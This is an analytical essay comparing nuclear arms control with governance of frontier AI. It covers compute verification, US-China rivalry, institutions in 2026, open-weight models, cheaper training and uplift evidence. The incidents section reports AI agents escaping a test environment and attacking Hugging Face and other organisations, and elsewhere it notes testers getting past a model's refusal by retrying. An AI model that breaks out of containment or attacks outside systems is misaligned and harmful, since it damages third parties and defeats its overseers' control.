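More recent research adds ways to check chips without relying on the chips themselves. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of verification, including on-chip tools, external devices such as network taps and power sensors, and whistleblower programmes. If each layer missed half of all violations and the layers failed independently, 1.6 per cent of violations would get past all six. But a secret data centre might escape most of the layers. Rival countries also may not trust any processor the other side supplies. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses this problem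 by monitoring the data that enters and leaves a group of chips.

Most of these methods work only where inspectors already have access. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) therefore starts from a system in which countries move their chips into monitored facilities. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), checks on monitored chips cannot rule out research or training in secret data centres. The IAEA had the same problem in Iraq before 1991.

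Governments could begin physical inspections now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates them as ready to use, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. It also cites a judgement that the highest level of assurance, meant to catch a developer who is actively deceiving inspectors, is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

Baker recommends starting with a limited system that governments can strengthen quickly if they later agree to. The strongest nuclear inspection systems all followed weaker ones. IAEA inspectors, for example, began with research reactors and later covered all of a country's nuclear facilities. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that a system could start by checking where exported American chips are, who uses them and for what. These checks would help the United States enforce its own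 rules and show whether the methods work well enough for an international agreement.

The comparison with fissile material has limits. Chips emit no radiation, so border detectors cannot find them, and inspectors cannot swab an emptied data centre for traces of them. Chips also have many harmless uses, such as weather forecasting and drug research, while highly enriched uranium has few.

Fissile material also differs from AI chips because it ends up inside the weapon. A country that hands over all its plutonium can no longer have plutonium bombs, but a finished AI model is a file that can remain after the chips that trained it are taken away. Physics also determines roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, while any limit on training compute is based on a guess about which models will be dangerous.

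AI chips are easier to control than plutonium in one respect, because they fall behind newer chips within a few years, while plutonium stays usable in weapons for decades. Someone who relies on smuggled chips therefore has to keep smuggling to stay near the frontier.

### What inspections would reveal

Harmful uses of AI are hard to distinguish from legitimate ones. A model that helps a company find flaws in its own software can also help an attacker find them in someone else's. Training a model is also becoming harder to distinguish from running it for customers (inference). Much of the computation in reinforcement learning looks like inference, because developers have a model produce huge numbers of answers and then train it on how good they were.

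A treaty could limit the size of all training runs, whatever their purpose. Inspectors would then need to measure only how much computation each run used, but the limit would also block harmless large runs.

Whether countries would tolerate inspection is less certain. Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a certain size. The agreement would face the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe, because inspectors who check a declaration may also learn the other side's training methods. Daley adds that better AI tools could worsen this conflict, because tools that help an analyst detect more cheating in a set of logs would probably also help the analyst extract more secrets from them.

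Technology alone cannot decide how much doubt about compliance is acceptable. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Both figures were political judgements. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that required inspectors.

Baker is more optimistic because nearly all countries have disclosed where their nuclear power plants are, and the superpowers disclosed the locations of their missile bases. This is good evidence that governments could agree to list their data centres, but weaker evidence that they would let foreign inspectors check the computations, which is closer to letting them examine the design of a warhead. AI researchers are trying to develop a digital equivalent of the covers that hid warhead designs from New START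 inspectors.

Private ownership adds another obstacle, because the companies that train frontier models guard their methods from rivals at home and abroad. But there are few of them, and governments can license large companies much more easily than they can police millions of individuals.

Governments are also suspicious of hardware from rival countries. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its chips contained tracking and shut-down functions, which Nvidia denied. If chips were designed to report on their users, the American and Chinese governments would both have to trust that the chips did nothing else.

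### Rivalry between the United States and China

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) distinguishes the IAEA's inspections of civilian nuclear programmes from rivals' checks on each other's nuclear weapons, two kinds of verification that AI researchers often mix up.

The two kinds of verification suit different AI agreements. An NPT for AI could restrict other countries while leaving the United States and China free to compete, as the original treaty left the nuclear powers free to do. But by Kahl's figures, it would exempt the companies that hold about 80 per cent of the world's AI compute. To cover most frontier training, an agreement would need the two governments to accept limits on their own companies. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted limits on their own missiles only after decades of rivalry.

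American control over the supply of advanced chips does little to help secure China's cooperation. The United States can deny chips to a small country that refuses to cooperate, without needing China's help. But China has already lost access to the most advanced chips, so the United States has less left to threaten it with.

In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth describes the two countries as caught in a prisoner's dilemma in which both would be safer if they slowed down, but each fears that the other would cheat. Daley expects rivals to exchange warnings about training runs only if neither thinks that a small, temporary lead would give it lasting dominance. A leader that expected to keep its dominance would have no reason to warn the other.

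Hatz describes a similar argument by Boudreaux and colleagues, who think the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. They think a comparable AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance would look like. But the United States and China already share some concerns. At a British summit in 2023, both joined more than 20 governments in acknowledging the risks of misused or uncontrolled AI, as Wasil and colleagues note.

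Enforcement is the weakest condition. The United States and China can each veto action by the UN Security Council, so neither could expect the Council to punish it. Hatz reports that Hendrycks and colleagues suggest deterrence instead, in which each country would hold back because the other could sabotage its AI projects. That might discourage a sudden attempt at dominance, but it would also let each country use the other's list of declared data centres to choose targets. In 1946, the Soviet government feared that a list of its nuclear plants would serve the same purpose.

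Hardware could in principle provide a form of enforcement that the nuclear system lacks. *How to Catch a GPU* describes controls that limit what a chip can do and authorities that approve workloads before they run. A government would not have to punish a violation if the chip could not carry it out. The difficulty is persuading a rival to depend on chips that someone else can disable.

The speed of AI development makes every condition harder to meet. Governments took 22 years to get from the Baruch Plan to the NPT, while AI companies release new models every few months. An AI treaty would need a way to change its limits without fresh ratification, as members of the Montreal Protocol can for ozone-depleting chemicals.

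On the scale used for the five treaties, frontier AI would currently score 6 out of 12, slightly below chemical weapons. It would get 2 points each for few actors and a chokepoint, 1 each for tolerable inspection and the leading powers' shared interest, and 0 each for distinguishable use and enforcement. But the scale leaves out how much governments want the technology, and this omission was its main failing for landmines and biological weapons. Governments and companies want advanced AI very much, so the prospects for controlling it are probably worse than the score suggests.

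### Uses of the nuclear comparison

Hatz reviewed 43 academic and policy works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear record. The works cover the early development of powerful technologies, strategy between rival states, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. She found that they often do not propose copying a nuclear institution. Some borrow concepts such as deterrence, others study what failed, and others cite the boldness of the 1946 plans to argue that governments should now consider equally radical ideas.

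Hatz thinks critics who list differences between AI and nuclear weapons miss part of the comparison's value, because learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself useful. This is a good reason to study nuclear history, but it does not show that nuclear-style control of AI would work, and she notes that most analyses of an "IAEA for AI" stress the model's limitations.

Her sample also has a selection effect. She included only works that engage with a nuclear case or theory and make recommendations for AI. Researchers who thought the comparison useless had little reason to write such a work.

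### The case for an IAEA or an NPT for AI

In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They proposed an authority that could inspect projects above a certain level of capability or compute, require audits, and restrict how companies release their models. Under the proposal, governments would need to control only the few projects near the frontier.

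Other proposals adapt the bargain in the NPT. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Haydn Belfield of Google DeepMind proposes a Secure Chips Agreement. Countries outside the agreement would lose access to the most advanced chips, which would give those that wanted them a reason to join. A separate agency would handle monitoring. Hatz describes another proposal, the "NPT+" of Emery-Xu and colleagues, which would let a limited number of actors have advanced AI, set norms for its use and share its benefits with the rest.

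Such agreements could attract countries without frontier companies if they offered enough in return, as the IAEA does with civilian nuclear technology. Wasil and colleagues add that an AI agency would have to decide how much power to give the leading countries. The IAEA reserves 13 of the 35 seats on its board for countries with advanced nuclear technology and elects the rest. But Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a club of advanced countries could deepen global inequality, a charge critics also make against the nuclear system.

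Some researchers have drafted treaties. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, drawing on the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the same two treaties as the strongest precedents for binding rules with inspections.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains one of the most demanding draft agreements. A coalition of countries would limit the size of training runs and give inspectors continuing physical access to chips. It would also restrict research that could make the limits useless, such as work on training dangerous models with much less compute. Countries that did not join would face export controls and sanctions.

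The plan needs the ban on research, but the ban is very hard to verify because a researcher can work out a better algorithm on paper, without the chips and electricity that a training run uses. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, which builds on the draft, suggests reviewing training runs on monitored chips for new methods and checking their data. Inspectors would still need a workable definition of a prohibited improvement.

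In *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, Ivo Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, argues that governments apply a double standard because they do not let private companies own nuclear weapons, yet place few limits on AI, which its makers compare to nuclear material. The makers' comparison does not prove that AI is dangerous, and some of them may gain from making their products sound powerful, but it weakens any argument they make that oversight is unreasonable.

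The best argument for these proposals is that frontier training currently needs scarce chips and large data centres, so governments could learn how to inspect it while few companies are involved. If they wait for proof of danger, they may miss that opportunity. This argument does not depend on AI being just like a bomb.

### The case against

Critics have questioned the analogy since the first proposals. According to Hatz, Ian Stewart objected in 2023 that AI is digital and hard to detect, and that private actors play a large part in developing it. Kevin Klyman and Raphael Piliero argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) that nuclear facilities are easy to notice, while nobody can recall an AI model once a company has released it.

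AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI has no input like plutonium that governments can keep from others, and that compute is only the nearest equivalent. The claim seems too strong for the largest training runs today, because export controls have made advanced chips harder to get in China. It would be much more accurate if developers came to need few chips.

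*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) compares an American president, who has sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, with the head of an AI company, who can decide to release a model that other people may later use to cause great harm. Gibbons thinks the analogy helps when it draws attention to this concentration of power. But unlike the immediate harm from a missile, the harm from a model depends on what its users do afterwards. She wants the US government to have more time to address the threats, and thinks the idea of a new Manhattan Project misdirects policy.

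Panda and the political scientist Christopher LaRoche argued more broadly in *Foreign Affairs* in September 2026 that the analogy gives nuclear institutions too much credit. Pressure from the superpowers, and sometimes cost, often did more to restrain governments than those institutions did. The world also came close to nuclear war in 1962. They add that AI spreads through the whole economy, and that its makers are mostly private companies that move faster than regulators.

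This account broadly matches the country histories and weakens the case for relying on a new agency alone. It does less to weaken proposals based on chips. If pressure from powerful states explains much of the success of nuclear control, a country that controls the supply of chips can apply similar pressure, at least to countries other than its main rival.

LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in an October podcast, *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks. The two tasks are connected because a treaty can reach private companies only through national law, so a government that cannot inspect its own AI companies has little to offer a foreign partner.

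Some critics reject the goal of AI arms control as well as the model. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, start from the premise that AI could greatly increase a state's power. If they are right about its military value, a country that kept an agreement while its rival cheated would run a serious risk. But both sides would also have reason to fear losing the race, so the argument makes verification more important without showing that it is impossible.

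### Institutions in late 2026

Governments have so far set up arrangements that do much less than these proposals would. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to report on the risks and benefits of AI, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for states to discuss policy. The Assembly scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026. Both the panel and the dialogue cover only non-military AI, so they leave out much of what would concern an arms-control negotiator.

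The United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China on 25 September 2026, along with a channel to communicate about AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two governments planned another exchange by November. Such a channel could help prevent an accident from turning into a confrontation, but it does not limit what either country builds.

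Four days later President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary White House accord. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The auditor could provide some verification, but only of American companies and with no foreign government taking part.

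| Arrangement | Function | Power over those who do not comply |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Information | None |
| UN Global Dialogue | Information, and discussion of possible standards | None |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Information | None announced |
| White House accord | Standards, with some verification by private auditors | None in law |
| American chip export controls | Enforcement | Refused licences and penalties under American law |

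Only the export controls can deny anyone access to the technology, and one country set them without giving others a say. No international body can inspect a data centre. The nuclear system was at a similar stage in 1946, when the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons and a UN commission met to discuss control, but there were no inspectors.

### The 2026 incidents and Hiroshima

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that can carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nearly 700 agents took part, according to AFP's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026). Anthropic then checked its logs and found its models had attacked the systems of three outside organisations during tests. Daalder treats these events as the moment the warnings came true.

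Panda and LaRoche disagree, arguing that AI has not yet had an event like the bombing of Hiroshima, which turned fear into political action. The incidents were remote from most people's lives and did no large-scale damage, so they are unlikely to create lasting pressure for oversight. It is also disputed what the incidents show. Anthropic attributed its cases to mistakes people made in setting up tests, so those cases are evidence of poor safeguards as well as of dangerous models.

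The political response was nevertheless quick. The United States, Britain and Canada called for a UN atomic energy commission about three months after Hiroshima. The US–China dialogue and the White House accord came within about eleven weeks of the attack on Hugging Face. The incidents probably made it easier to agree on both, although the timing alone is not proof that they were the cause.

The international responses to nuclear weapons and AI differ much more in content than in speed. In 1946 the United States offered to hand its most powerful weapon to an international authority, on terms that favoured the United States. So far neither the United States nor China has publicly offered to let foreign inspectors into its AI data centres.

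Even the bombing of Hiroshima did not produce a working system of control. The UN Atomic Energy Commission failed, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after the bombing. A disaster caused by AI might persuade governments to negotiate, but they would still have to agree on who inspects whom and what the inspectors may see.

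## AI models that can be copied or trained cheaply

Inspectors could monitor frontier training as long as it requires tens of thousands of chips, but dangerous capabilities can still spread beyond large data centres in two ways. First, a finished model is a file, so if someone publishes or steals its weights (its trained parameters), anyone who gets the file can copy it at almost no cost. Second, training methods keep improving, so other developers can train an equally capable model with far less compute.

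### Published and stolen weights

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. It fits on an ordinary hard disk, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer it in a little over two hours.

Publishing a model's weights has benefits. People can run an open-weight model privately, adapt it to their own work and rely on it without fear that the provider will change it, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the British government's AI Security Institute. Some safety research also requires access to the weights.

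A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up control of it. A company that hosts a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, repair weak safeguards and shut the model down, but it can do none of this to a copy on someone else's computer. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests before they publish it, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily. AISI's testers didn't need to undo the training when DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused one of their hacking tasks. They got past the refusal by trying again a few times.

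Closed models can also leak. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. Many people had legitimate access to the weights, so the leak is weak evidence about models that companies guard closely. Hatz describes a more general argument by the philosopher Toby Ord, based on Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project. Ord expects that even with security like that at Los Alamos, key ideas in AI would leak and rival teams would stay close behind.

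Model weights are in one respect easier to protect than ideas, because nobody can memorize a terabyte of data. If a company limited unexplained outgoing traffic to one megabit per second, a thief would need about 93 days to copy a terabyte of weights over the network, although an employee with a hard disk could do it much faster. No reliable public count of stolen frontier models exists, and both thieves and victims have reasons to keep thefts secret. Publishing a model gives it to everyone at once, whereas a government that steals one may keep it to itself.

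A competitor may not need a model's weights to imitate it, because it can use distillation, which means training a new model on the existing one's answers. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, may be an "illegal distillation" of two American models. Nobody has confirmed this, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios. If distillation works that well, guarding the weights is not enough, because a paying customer could collect the answers.

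### How far open models lag behind closed ones

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It compared models using an index that combines many benchmarks, or standard tests. It measured the lag on each day by counting back to the most recent date when the leading model was not clearly better than that day's best open model. When the open model had to score higher outright, the lag was six months.

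Open models may be further behind closed ones than public benchmarks suggest. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. Companies also hold back some of their best closed models. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks show. If the same were true of Epoch's main estimate, the lag would be nearly eight months.

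AISI measured hacking ability separately, with 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, and with simulated computer networks that models had to attack from start to finish. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the networks, it matched a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. Open models released between January and September 2025 had lagged by six to ten months in AISI's tests, so the gap seems to have shrunk, but the new estimate comes from only two models.

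Other measurements are similar. Lyptus Research tested models on 291 offensive hacking tasks and estimated about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the leading open model on its hacking index in October 2026.

These estimates may not predict the next lag, because progress is uneven. AISI says that two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen, and it does not know whether open models will repeat them. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it significantly below the newest closed models.

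These estimates use different methods, but all put the lag at less than a year. The Soviet Union took four years to match the first American bomb, and its success did not give the bomb to anyone else.

### Cheaper training and fixed thresholds

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, a capability that takes *C*₀ operations today will take

*C* = *C*₀ / *g*ᵗ

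after *t* years.

Estimates of *g* vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, lists three low estimates. Epoch AI found that the compute requirement halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about fourfold, and Gundlach and colleagues estimated about threefold.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated a gain of about sixfold from better methods. The researchers combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each of 179 models. Each generation of Meta's Llama models came in several sizes trained in the same way, so they used these models to estimate how much extra compute improves capability. They attributed the remaining improvement in leading models to better methods. The result depends heavily on which Llama generation they used,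 with central estimates of fivefold, fourfold and 20-fold for the three generations. Their full range runs from no gain to 50-fold.

The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published in December 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Despite the title, the median of the paper's calculated rates is 16-fold a year. The paper forecasts about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80 per cent chance that the figure lies between 2 and 200.

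MIRI's post is about catch-up progress, meaning how quickly the cost of matching an existing capability falls. This is the rate that matters most for a treaty meant to keep a known capability from spreading. But the measured rate may partly reflect distillation or tuning for public benchmarks, so it may overstate how much training methods have improved.

The table shows how different rates would affect a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today. It assumes the same chips, used at the same share of their capacity, as the earlier example of a 100-day run.

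| Yearly gain | Operations needed after five years | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 29,000 for 100 days |
| 3-fold | 4 × 10²³ | About 120 for 100 days |
| 6-fold | 1.3 × 10²² | About 4 for 100 days |
| 16-fold | 10²⁰ | 1 for three days |

At 60-fold, a single chip could do the work in about five minutes. That is hard to believe, which suggests the fastest rates cannot last five years or do not apply to such small training runs. But even at the lowest estimates, a training run that now needs one of the world's largest data centres would need only a few equipment racks.

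Suppose a treaty requires inspection of every training run above 10²⁶ operations. As training becomes more efficient, developers could soon reach the same capability below that threshold without declaring anything. If governments lower the threshold to keep up, inspectors have to cover many more sites. There might be 20 sites with at least 29,000 chips, for example, and ten times as many each time the minimum size falls tenfold. After five years, the treaty would then have to cover about 4,900 sites if training efficiency triples each year, and about 156,000 if it increases sixfold each year. Many of these sites would belong to universities and ordinary businesses.

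Epoch AI's data show that models trained with less compute than a legal threshold can already match models trained with more. Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, well above the 10²⁶ threshold in California's law. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released six months later, scored about the same with roughly 86 times less compute. Epoch calls its estimate for Grok 4 speculative, but it would have to be five times too high for the model to fall below California's threshold.

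The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, although regulators can also designate smaller models. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 exceeded that threshold in 2023. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, falls below it, with a fifth of GPT-4's training compute, but scores 20 points higher than GPT-4 on Epoch's index. That difference is more than twice the gap Epoch found between open and closed models.

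Developers can also start from a model that someone else has published. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai's statement that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains came from post-training, the training that follows the first and usually largest stage. Z.ai was building on its own work, but another company could do the same with a model whose weights are open. A treaty would then have to count the operations that earlier developers used. Otherwise, a dangerous model could fall under the threshold because its last developer did only a small part of the training.

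Large developers can apply the same better methods to more compute and stay ahead, so the most capable models may still need many chips. Ho and colleagues estimate that leading models gain about 0.55 units a year on their capability scale, and that better methods alone would add about 0.3 with compute held constant. On those figures, a treaty that froze the size of training runs would slow progress by nearly half.

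A freeze might have a larger effect than that, because some improvements work much better in large training runs. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by researchers at MIT FutureTech, attributes most of the past decade's gains in the first stage of training to such improvements. Most of the innovations they tested gave small gains that did not depend on scale and together came to less than tenfold. If they are right, small developers benefit much less than the table suggests. Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test whether progress depends on scale, and assumed the same rate at every scale.

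Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better training data, rather than better algorithms, may account for most of the gains. If so, a ban on publishing new algorithms would miss much of the problem, since developers can share datasets as easily as weights.

### Whether a model makes a novice dangerous

Someone who downloads a capable model may still be unable to carry out an attack. In biology, lack of hands-on skill has been a serious obstacle, and one large experiment tested how much AI helps beginners overcome it.

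Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Between June and August 2025, participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions, on tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could use both the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests.

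Four people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five people without it (6.6 per cent). Because so few people succeeded, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates is wide, running from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned the trial expecting about 40 per cent of the AI group and 19 per cent of the other group to succeed. At the success rates they saw, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

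Other results suggest that AI helped a little. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, falling behind only at the final step of one task. Using a statistical model chosen after the trial, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI models often gave wrong answers on the task that required analysing genetic sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some laboratory techniques are easier to learn by watching them than by reading instructions.

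Even a small improvement could matter if many people tried. For the core tasks, the same analysis estimated a 1.32-fold improvement, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Of 1,000 novices working under the trial's conditions, about 66 would succeed without AI and 87 with it. The number with AI could plausibly be from 45 to 155. A real attack would be much harder, because the trial supplied the laboratory and materials and did not require participants to combine the tasks into one project.

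However, the AI models in the trial are now more than a year old, and the participants had only four hours of training in using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

AI companies and governments have named the biological risks of AI among the most important emerging risks to study. Hong and colleagues note that leading models outperform experts on tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. But their trial suggests these tests may overstate how much a model helps a beginner in a real laboratory, perhaps because a beginner may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next.

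In hacking, an AI model can carry out much of the attack itself, so downloading one gives the user more of the capability than it would in biology. One of AISI's simulated attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 stalled at around step 11, and the simulated network had no defenders. Even so, the result is more direct evidence of a dangerous capability than the biology trial.

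### What delay can buy

On the scale that gave frontier AI 6 points out of 12, a dangerous model that anyone could download would score 1 at most, the same as biological weapons. It would have too many users to monitor, and once people had the file, no supplier could withhold it. Nobody could tell harmful use from legitimate use without searching private computers, which few people would tolerate, and governments could not punish anonymous users. The one possible point is for a shared American and Chinese interest in preventing the model's release, though Chinese companies have so far published many of the strongest open models.

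Delay is therefore a more realistic aim than permanent control. AI Frontiers argues that export controls give a country time before its competitors catch up, and that the important question is how to use that time. AISI similarly sees the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare before attackers can get the same capability without safeguards.

The lag has been measured, but how much protection it provides is mostly conjecture. The protection probably depends on how quickly defenders can act. Companies can often fix a flaw in a web browser within days, while a hospital may keep vulnerable equipment for ten years, and better air filters would also take years to install. A six-month lag therefore provides much more protection in the first case than in the other two.

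Fixing security flaws quickly can create a new danger, because attackers can study a fix to find the flaw. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

Companies that run closed models on their own servers can monitor users and cut them off. It is much less clear how many attacks this prevents. Someone who loses access to a closed model can switch to an open one, so monitoring mainly limits access to capabilities that open models do not yet have.

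Evidence is mixed on whether the strongest systems will remain too expensive for most attackers to run. AISI calculated that a long attempt at one of its simulated attacks cost about $85 with either of two leading closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At the lowest price, 10,000 attempts would cost about $12,000, although the cheapest model did not get as far in the attack. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

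But spending more on running a model can make it much more capable. In the Lyptus tests, GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks that take a person about three hours when it had two million tokens (fragments of text), and tasks that take more than ten hours when it had ten million. Cost may therefore limit the scale and difficulty of attacks more than it keeps people from attempting them. Governments could still watch for very large users of rented chips, even if they could not find someone running one copy at home.

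Defenders may also keep better models than attackers. The measured lag shows that better closed models exist, but defenders still need access to them, and attackers may have access too. Nobody has shown that a lead of a few months offsets the attacker's advantage of needing to find only one weakness.
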